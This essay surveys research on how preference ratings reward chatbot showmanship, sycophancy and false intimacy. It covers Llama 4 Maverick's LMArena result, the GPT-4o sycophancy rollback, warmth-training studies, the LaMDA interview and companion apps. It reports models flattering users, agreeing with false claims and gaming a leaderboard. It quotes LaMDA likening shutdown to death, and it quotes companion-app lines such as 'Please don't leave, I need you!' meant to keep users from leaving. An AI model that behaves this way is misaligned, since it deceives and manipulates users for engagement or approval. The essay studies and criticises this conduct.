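Prose can impress readers without a speaker's voice or gestures. Armstrong (1980) extended the Doctor Fox idea to academic writing, suggesting that readers who can't understand a paper may decide that it is very advanced, partly to justify the time they have spent on it. Chatbot replies more often impress through length, formatting and an excited tone.

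### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". Developers could not download that version. The German news site heise noted in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* that Meta had described the experimental version as optimised for conversation and that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models.

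After users complained, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. LMArena also changed its policies and said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the experimental model's answers in these contests were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. The model ranked second on the main leaderboard and fifth when LMArena adjusted for features such as length and formatting. The standard version, which LMArena added shortly afterwards, ranked 32nd.

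The drop from second to 32nd isn't a controlled measure of what showmanship can achieve, because the two versions may have differed in more than style. The Decoder also cautions that the differences in score between models were often marginal, so a small change could move a model many places. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the experimental version by only three places, which suggests that they weren't the whole explanation. The rest of its advantage may have come from its tone, which such an adjustment can easily miss, or from better answers.

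The evidence about tone is mostly anecdotal. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter said it was hard to find a Maverick answer that didn't open by praising the user's question. This kind of excitement overlaps with flattery, and raters may count it as sycophancy.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 models that Meta tested privately on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4. LMArena allowed some companies to test several models privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Choosing the best of 27 models is the same procedure as choosing the best of several replies. If all 27 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high. If the models also differed in style, the choice would favour whichever style voters liked.

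Companies can also learn voters' tastes from data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited additional data from the site can give a model a relative gain of up to 112% on a test drawn from the same kind of prompts. It describes this gain as overfitting to the Arena rather than an improvement in general quality.

### When liveliness is a merit

A correct answer is little use to someone who stops reading halfway through. The students who heard a flat lecture with 14 teaching points did worse on the test than those who heard a lively one with four. A chatbot may likewise have to hold someone's attention through a long or tedious task.

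Vedula, Castellucci and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Interesting Facts to Enhance User Engagement with Conversational Interfaces*, studied an Amazon cooking assistant that guides people through recipes. They gave some users interesting facts, such as that a dentist invented candyfloss in 1897. Average satisfaction was 40% higher in the 150 conversations with this feature than in the 300 without it, and the conversations were 37% longer.

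Longer conversations can mean that people are enjoying themselves or that the assistant is wasting their time. More tellingly, the share of users who finished their recipe rose by 5%, and so did the number of returning users, but Vedula and colleagues report no significance test for either.

Human judges who read 50 of the conversations thought that 22% of the turns containing an extra fact might bore, frustrate or distract the user. To limit interruptions, the assistant spaced the facts out and, once cooking had started, asked permission before giving one.

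The two expert annotators who helped select the facts considered novelty the most important quality of a relevant fact, followed by ease of understanding, conciseness and, last, informativeness. GPT-4, given the same guidelines, most often chose informativeness, and it agreed with the humans about whether a fact was interesting only 44% of the time. Replacing human raters with an AI model could therefore change what a chatbot learns to treat as interesting.

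This assistant's facts came from a collection of 1,379, each with a source, which kept it from being lively at the expense of accuracy. Vedula and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5, already an ageing model, to write 50 interesting cooking facts. They were suitable for the conversation, but 16% were false or had no evidence to support them. One described a museum in Cincinnati about the history of the can opener. The museum doesn't exist, but it's a charming detail that a rater without a search engine would have little reason to doubt.

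## Preference ratings and flattery

One reader noticed that Llama 4 Maverick kept praising users' questions, which may have won it votes without improving its answers. Long before such chatbots existed, Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether a computer's flattery affects people and whether it works the same way as flattery from a person. Forty-one people worked on a task with a computer and received one of three kinds of feedback, so each group had about 14 people and the experiment could detect only fairly large effects. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, cite this study, along with newer research, as evidence that a computer's praise influences people's mood, trust and evaluations even when they recognise it as insincere.

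Sycophancy includes unwarranted praise as well as unwarranted agreement. Raters who are asked only which reply is better can still choose the sycophantic one, especially when the chatbot is replying to them.

### Judging answers to yourself

Suppose someone writes, "I cancelled on a friend an hour before her dinner party because I was tired. That's fair enough, isn't it?" One reply agrees that everyone needs rest. The other is sympathetic, but points out that the friend had probably started cooking, and suggests an apology. The person who cancelled may prefer the agreeable reply because it is more pleasant to read. They may also think it is the better answer, because they already believed that cancelling was fair and so a reply that agrees looks accurate to them.

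Raters who favour an agreeable reply because they mistakenly think it is accurate are harder to correct than those who favour it because it flatters them. Telling raters to ignore their feelings and choose the most accurate reply won't help if they are wrong about what is accurate. Someone outside the conversation who read the same two replies would have less reason to favour the agreeable one.

Even raters who make no mistakes can teach a reward model to favour agreement. Suppose 80% of users' claims are true and raters always choose the accurate reply. The reply that agrees with the user then wins 80% of comparisons. A reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones will score agreement higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. A chatbot trained on that reward will learn to agree with false claims too.

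### What predicted preference in 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, funnier or closer to the user's own views. The researchers then fitted a model that predicts the crowdworkers' choices from the features:

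probability of choosing A over B = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight, and the function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in reward split into 23 parts.

The 23 features predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices in pairs held back for testing. This was nearly as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data, which predicted about 72%.

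With everything else equal, no feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger. Truthfulness also helped a reply win. A 6-point advantage is a preference of 56 to 44. In the earlier example, strong optimisation turned a slightly smaller preference for compliments into a habit.

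Optimising for a reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from Anthropic's Claude 2 to choose the best of up to 32 replies, which made the replies less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. They were still more sycophantic than replies chosen with the same reward model after a request for truthfulness. During its own training, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor feedback to the user's opinion of a text and to repeat the user's mistakes, but it was already sycophantic when this stage of training began.

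The researchers also tested how often raters choose a persuasive falsehood over the truth. For each of 266 misconceptions, they wrote a prompt in which a user states the misconception and asks for comment. Crowdworkers then chose between a reply that agreed convincingly and one that explained the mistake. They tended to choose the explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Claude 2's reward model scored the false reply higher in 45% of the hardest cases. When the true reply corrected the user without explaining anything, the false one scored higher 95% of the time, though this may have been because it was a fuller answer rather than because it agreed with the user.

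The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each false reply from 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers couldn't look anything up, and they were not the people who held the misconceptions. Their mistakes are therefore evidence that a well-written falsehood can fool an outside reader, not that people like being told they are right.

### Advice that takes the user's side

More direct evidence comes from people who rated advice about their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. They approved in 51% of cases even on Reddit posts where forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

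The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and the other disapproved. The table shows how ratings given by people who talked to the endorsing version differed from those given by the other group, on scales from 1 to 7.

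| Rating after the live conversation | Difference with the endorsing chatbot |
|---|---|
| Being in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.61 |

A developer who asked these people about quality, trust or future use would have chosen the endorsing version on any of the three measures. Participants often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many took its agreement for good judgement. The endorsing version was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

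In one of the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval influenced their view of the dispute just as much.

The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear whether participants liked the approval or disliked the criticism. This distinction hardly matters for training, because the approving reply gets the higher score either way. The timing of the ratings probably matters more, because participants gave them right after the conversation, before anyone could have lost a friend by following the advice.

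### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the users' ratings had probably contributed, because they sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

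OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of users made sycophancy worse in some cases. Later research by Bhattacharjee and colleagues makes this plausible. They gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a message designed to elicit agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14, by an average of 7 percentage points. In GPT-4o, it rose from about 28% to 46%. No one was rating these replies, so a user's profile can make a model more sycophantic after its training has ended.

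Expert testers talk to each new OpenAI model before release, and some said that this one "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. The results of the standard tests generally looked good, as did those of an A/B test with a small number of users. OpenAI decided to go ahead because those users seemed to like the model.

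OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI had trained the update partly on the same kind of ratings. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings will produce more of it, and the added flattery will raise the model's score on a test based on those ratings. The testers could notice the problem because they judged the model's behaviour differently.

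In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first and shorter account, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it also committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs data. The episode is therefore strong evidence that users' ratings can fail to reveal sycophancy, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused it.

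### When users want less

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a more sycophantic chatbot was less popular, so people do not always prefer more agreement. They had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. A version instructed to be more sycophantic was 59 points more likely to do so.

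Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They also seemed less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker.

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared approval with disapproval. Both chatbots in this study sided with the user, one more than the other. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. People may also want more support after a quarrel than when choosing investments.

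The ordinary chatbot's advice also brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% expected the advice to push these people apart. A chatbot can evidently favour the user's side and still mention enough facts and counterarguments to change some minds.

The researchers also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and found no sign that models were becoming more sycophantic over time. If ratings push chatbots to agree with users more and more, something else has been offsetting that effect.

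### Three sets of human comparisons

The Meta researchers who trained models on rubrics for values such as supportiveness also measured how much people's choices favour agreement. They used an AI grader to score replies from 0 (a strong challenge to what the user had said) to 6 (explicit validation). The last column of the table is the share of preferred replies that were more agreeable than the rejected ones, minus the share that were less agreeable.

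| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

When the two replies differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. (These figures don't adjust for other differences between the replies, such as length or accuracy.)

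Much of this preference is harmless, because a user who says something true should usually get agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made a separate count of replies that agreed when they should have challenged the user. On that count, preferred replies were just 2.3 points worse than rejected ones in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. But they warn that a dataset full of valid claims can teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general, as in the example where 80% of claims were true.

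The results also depend on what the user claimed. A positive number in the next table means people tended to prefer the more agreeable reply.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
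| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When a moral claim was invalid, the preference for agreement largely disappeared or reversed in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment but was strongest in Chatbot Arena.

Raters in the three datasets were in different positions. Arena voters are real users judging answers to their own messages. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers were told to choose as if they had written the requests. Community Alignment asked people in five countries to choose among four replies for a project on diverse values, which may have encouraged them to think more carefully about those values. The pattern and the effect of stakes both fit the idea that people prefer agreement most when the claim is their own. When a mistake could do more harm, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

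The two datasets differed in more than the raters' position. Arena had more invalid claims than HH-RLHF, and more users who signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement. The two replies in each Arena comparison also usually came from different models, which could differ in many other ways. Some of the categories may also be small. The researchers reported any with more than 100 comparisons, and with only 100, a figure such as +23.4 could easily be off by 14 points. A fair test would show the same replies to the people who made the claims and to strangers.

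### Enthusiasm and grovelling

Some kinds of flattery put people off. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people in three samples read conversations between a user and a chatbot, then rate the chatbot. They began with 30 statements and kept eight, which formed three groups according to how people's answers varied together:

- **Uncritical agreement:** the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint and didn't disagree with it or question the user's assumptions.
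- **Obsequiousness:** it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- **Excitement:** it was enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage with the user.

Participants in the second and third samples also rated the chatbot's empathy, trustworthiness and quality of information, and said whether they would want to use it. The table gives the correlations in each of these samples.

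| Part of the scale | Empathy | Trust | Information quality | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 0.34, 0.34 | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | 0.09, −0.06 | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 | −0.18, −0.23 |
| Excitement | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.29, 0.32 |
| All eight statements | 0.32, 0.24 | −0.08, −0.11 | −0.11, −0.11 | −0.01, −0.01 |

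Ratings from readers like these would probably favour an excited tone and discourage obvious grovelling. They would do little to discourage uncritical agreement, which made a chatbot seem more empathetic without making it seem less trustworthy.

The correlations don't show what caused what. Someone who thinks a chatbot is trying to get into the user's good graces has already decided that it has an ulterior motive, so their lower trust is hardly a separate finding. Excitement is also a doubtful sign of sycophancy. On a five-point scale, chatbots instructed to flatter and agree scored only about 0.4 points higher on excitement than chatbots instructed to challenge the user. The gap was between 1.2 and 1.8 points on the other two factors.

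Ratings by three AI models on the same scale showed a gap in excitement of about 2 points. The models' general impression of sycophancy may have influenced these ratings, similar to a halo effect.

These people were also watching a chatbot flatter someone else. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, the participants received the approval themselves, and many called it fair.

### Tact that looks like flattery

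People can prefer gentler replies without preferring sycophancy. Psychologists use "conversational receptiveness" to mean language that shows willingness to engage with another person's view, even while disagreeing, for instance by acknowledging it or finding common ground. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common measures of sycophancy can distinguish it from receptiveness.

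In one study, an AI model made the wording of Reddit comments more receptive. The original comments told people they were in the wrong, and the rewrites kept that verdict in 97.9% of cases. Even so, the rewrites scored as substantially more sycophantic on measures of validation, indirectness, positivity and acceptance of the user's framing.

In a separate experiment, 200 people compared original replies with versions rewritten to be more receptive. They rated the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. The gain was 1.66 points among participants who agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, so sympathy for that person's case can't explain it. Rewriting chatbots' replies added only 0.13 points, probably because most were already fairly receptive. The larger gain for human comments may partly reflect how blunt Reddit comments can be, and the AI that rewrote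 them may also have improved the writing in other ways.

Isley and colleagues tested deference separately by giving models the same dispute twice, once in the words of the person asking and once in the third person. A score of 0.5 means the model was equally lenient both times, and a higher score means it favoured the person asking. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. A model that is too lenient towards everyone could still score 0.5.

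Asking the models for a more receptive tone also changed their verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models wrote their answer first and then revised its wording, they became much more receptive but their verdicts barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50. Ratings that favour a gentle tone might have the same side effect as the direct instruction. Isley and colleagues note that training models to be warm can also make them affirm false beliefs.

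### How much praise is too much?

Praise can be excessive even when a model doesn't change its verdict. "Great job working through the problem!" is a kind thing to say to a five-year-old who has done some simple arithmetic, but an engineer might find it odd. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore measured praise against what the situation called for:

excess praise = observed praise − warranted praise, or zero if the result is negative

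How much praise a user's contribution warrants depends on how good it is compared with what one would expect from that person. The researchers estimated the warranted praise from their own judgements of 1,000 replies and used an AI model to measure the praise actually given.

By this measure, the share of replies with excessive praise ranged from 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 32% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. When the researchers labeled replies themselves, they found excessive praise in 17.0% of GPT-5.4's and 18.6% of Claude's. The models were current in the first half of 2026. Many of the test messages were deliberately wrong or shallow, so the rates in ordinary use may be lower. People also differ on what counts as excessive, and two experienced schoolteachers agreed with the researchers only moderately (average kappa 0.45).

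Excessive praise varied widely by subject. According to the researchers' labels, GPT-5.4 and Claude each praised too much in less than 6% of replies about economics and chemistry. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 did so in 49.6% of replies and Claude in 29.6%. The messages also included meaningless statements that sound profound. Claude responded to one of these, "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", by praising its "poetic, contemplative quality".

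The models also adjusted their praise too little. For GPT-5.4, warranted praise rose about 200-fold from the least deserving messages to the most deserving, but the praise it gave rose only about fourfold. Asking for an opinion made excessive praise more common. Adding "What do you think?" to the user's message raised the rate for Qwen3 30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, from 20.4% to 37.7%.

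The study doesn't test whether ratings caused any of this. Ratings could help explain the difference between subjects, since a developer can check a chemistry answer automatically but has to rely more on someone's preferences to judge a moral argument. It may also just be easier to find something to praise in an argument than in a wrong number.

Most of the excess praise was for the user's ideas or results, especially for how insightful or nuanced they were, rather than for the user as a person. Moonshot's rule against opening with "Good question!" wouldn't cover a reply that calls the user's argument thoughtful halfway through.

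## Warmth, human-likeness and false intimacy

A chatbot can also appeal to people by sounding like someone who cares about them, and several rubrics reward this. Google offered SSA as a proxy for human-likeness, Li and colleagues had raters compare speakers on humanness, and the Alexa Prize asked customers how they felt about talking to the socialbot again. A reply such as "I missed you! How was your exam?" could score well on all three.

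Some rubrics include direct questions about closeness. Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 on how positive people had felt after a video conversation, then tested the model on eight criteria, including emotional connection and whether raters would talk to the chatbot again. The 300 crowdworkers read part of a conversation with several possible next replies and marked the replies that met each criterion.

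| Criterion | Actual human reply | Llama 2 before training | Llama 2 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional connection | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| Positivity | 16% | 27% | 44% |
| Would talk to again | 17% | 28% | 42% |
| Specific | 83% | 77% | 80% |
| Sensible | 85% | 80% | 81% |

Training raised the scores for closeness and barely changed those for specificity and sense. The human replies scored lowest on closeness, although they came from people who were really listening to someone. They were transcripts of speech, full of "uh huh" and "yeah", which probably counted against them. In one example, a speaker mentions seeing a psychiatrist by phone. The human reply says that people differ in whether they prefer phone, video or text, while the trained model says that this makes a lot of sense and is really great.

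The closeness scores varied a lot between repetitions of the test, and Lee and colleagues trained each model only once, so the size of the gains is uncertain. The low human scores still suggest that raters were judging how affectionate a reply sounds, and a chatbot can learn to sound affectionate without any connection to the user.

### What makes intimacy false

Suppose a user writes, "My dog died on Sunday, and the house is so quiet." Here are three warm replies, invented for illustration.

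| What the reply does | Example | Can it be false intimacy? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the user's feelings | "Coming home to that silence must be painful." | No |
| Claims feelings of its own | "I cried when I read that." | Yes |
| Claims a relationship | "You're my friend, and I thought about you all weekend." | Yes |

False intimacy is a display of feeling, shared experience or closeness that misrepresents what a model is or how it relates to the user. One example is an invented life story, such as "I lost my dog last year too." The reply about silence may misjudge the user, but it isn't false intimacy because it contains no claim about the chatbot.

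When a chatbot says "I cried", the claim is false, because a language model has no eyes. "That makes me sad" is disputed, because researchers have no agreed test for whether a model feels anything. The sentence is weak evidence either way, since a model can learn to write it from human text, or from raters who like it, whether or not it has feelings. A denial is equally weak evidence if the model was trained to deny having feelings.

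Some claims about a relationship are easier to check. An ordinary chatbot does nothing with a conversation between messages, so it can't have spent the weekend thinking about the user. But whether it can be a friend depends partly on what friendship requires.

### LaMDA and the Lemoine interview

LaMDA's quality rubric had no criterion for closeness, but its developers expected people to feel close to the chatbot. *LaMDA* warns that people extend social expectations to human-like systems even when they know the systems aren't human, and may answer a chatbot's disclosures with their own. The team also acknowledged that because crowdworkers labelled individual replies, its safety ratings couldn't capture harm that develops slowly, such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot.

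In the same year, an interview with LaMDA by the Google engineer Blake Lemoine and a collaborator became public. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) argued that LaMDA's case for being a person at least deserved examination. LaMDA said that "spending time with friends and family" gave it joy, that it got lonely after days without talking to anyone, and that being turned off would be like death. It told Lemoine "I like you, and I trust you", and later called him "friend".

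LaMDA had no family to spend time with. Its claim to be lonely is harder to assess, but its account was inconsistent. It said that it got lonely after days without company, and soon afterward said that its loneliness was different from a human's because it didn't experience that kind of separation.

Lemoine had noticed LaMDA describing things it couldn't have done, such as being in a classroom, and asked why. "I am trying to empathize," it answered, and said it wanted to tell people that it understood their feeling because it had felt the same in a similar situation. If so, it was presenting recognition of a feeling as shared experience. But this explanation is only another reply from the model, and there is no particular reason to trust it more than the classroom story.

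The interview cannot prove that training on SSI caused these claims. Lemoine invited them, for instance by asking a question that assumed LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. LaMDA had also learned from a huge amount of text by people who have families and get lonely.

The document combines nine conversations from two days. Lemoine and the collaborator reworded some questions and reordered some exchanges, but they quoted LaMDA's replies verbatim. They didn't know exactly which version of the model they had talked to, because Google's internal chat page hid this.

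### Training a model to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how training a model to be warm affects the rest of its behaviour. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style and keep the meaning and facts. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

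*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the warmth score, which compares how likely a text is to follow "The friend said" with how likely it is to follow "The stranger said". A model therefore scores as warmer when it sounds more like a friend.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medical questions, with an average of 7.4. It grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the researchers' example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one says it is sorry they feel that way and agrees that the Earth is flat.

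The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so retraining alone can't explain the warm models' mistakes. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also increased errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

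The models in this experiment weren't trained on ratings, so the results show a possible consequence of warmth but don't show that raters cause it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations for the link. People often sacrifice honesty for kindness in the text that models learn from, and raters may have rewarded warm replies over correct ones in earlier training.

The trade-off may be avoidable. When Isley and colleagues had models answer first and soften the tone afterwards, the wording became gentler with almost no change in the verdicts. The five models in the warmth experiment date from 2024, and the trade-off may be smaller in newer ones.

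### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

Ratings usually come from a first encounter, but many people talk to the same chatbot for months. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed people for four weeks. They identified a direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Their definition of this behaviour included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment in the user. Adding the direction while the model writes makes its replies warmer and more personal, and subtracting it makes them colder and more formal. Users can't easily undo this effect by asking for a different tone.

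The researchers randomly assigned 1,996 British adults to one of five versions, with strengths from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, half of them about personal matters and half about UK policy. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. Points are on scales from 0 to 100, and SD stands for standard deviations.

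| Outcome | Measure | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Engaging, first conversation | +11 points |
| Ratings | Engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| Ratings | Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Wish to continue | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Wish to continue | Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
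| Wellbeing | Positive mood right after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Wellbeing | Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
| Wellbeing | Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

The relationship-seeking versions lost most of their early advantage in engagement because people tired of them about as fast as they warmed to the others. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the remaining 4-point gap would have closed after about 11 more conversations, though the trends may well have levelled off.

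The data are hard to reconcile with warm and cold chatbots differing by more than 0.05 standard deviations in their effect on emotional health. This comparison doesn't show whether using a chatbot at all is good or bad for people. Participants who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations, but about the same as a separate group who had talked to the model only once. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect a missed opportunity more than direct harm.

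A strength of +0.5 was the most appealing, and it also produced the most attachment and the strongest wish for AI companionship. The warmest version scored lower on all three. The researchers also had an AI model grade 100 chatbots from 2023 to 2025. Relationship-seeking increased over that period, and the typical 2025 model was comparable to a strength of about 0.3. Ratings might therefore discourage gushing but still steer developers towards the level of warmth that produces the most attachment.

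Some of the closeness was an illusion. Half of the participants had a version with no memory of previous conversations, yet they still found the relationship-seeking versions 13 points more personalised. Steering also raised the average score on a standard sycophancy test, from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, though both strengths were beyond the range used in the trial. This supports the link that Ibrahim and colleagues found by a different method.

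After a month with a relationship-seeking version, participants also rated AI assistants in general 11 points higher on seeming conscious and 4.9 points higher on actually being conscious, though most still thought they weren't. People disagree about whether AI assistants are conscious, but a chatbot's warmer tone is a poor reason to believe they are.

### ChatGPT and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a professional-sounding voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

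On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain either change.

People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more.

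People used the expressive voice longest, averaging 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the professional voice and 4.4 for text. After controlling for time spent, its users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, though this advantage shrank with heavy use. These results can't be credited to warmth alone, because the text version gave empathetic replies more often than either voice did.

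The effect of personal topics is also unclear. In this trial, people who discussed personal topics showed less emotional dependence than those who chose their topics freely, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more than those who discussed policy. The studies used different comparison topics and measures, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

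Fang and colleagues also asked participants how they saw the chatbot. Those who thought it recognised their negative feelings and showed concern tended to socialise more with other people. Those who thought it was affected by their emotions and shared them tended to depend on it more. This fits the distinction between recognising feelings and claiming to have them. But the analysis was exploratory, and people who were already attached to the chatbot may have been more willing to believe that it felt something.

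### Prolonged goodbyes

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, often earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when someone tries to leave. In 200 conversations on each of six popular apps, GPT-4o played a user and said goodbye after four exchanges.

On five of the apps, 37% of the answers were attempts to keep the user from leaving, for example by complaining that it was too soon to go or saying that the chatbot needed them. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did this, so a companion doesn't have to be clingy. The audit can't show whether companies designed this behaviour, users' ratings rewarded it, or the models were imitating possessive characters from fiction.

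De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such answers work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye, after which the participants could leave. The table shows three of the six answers they compared.

| Chatbot's answer to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
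| "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

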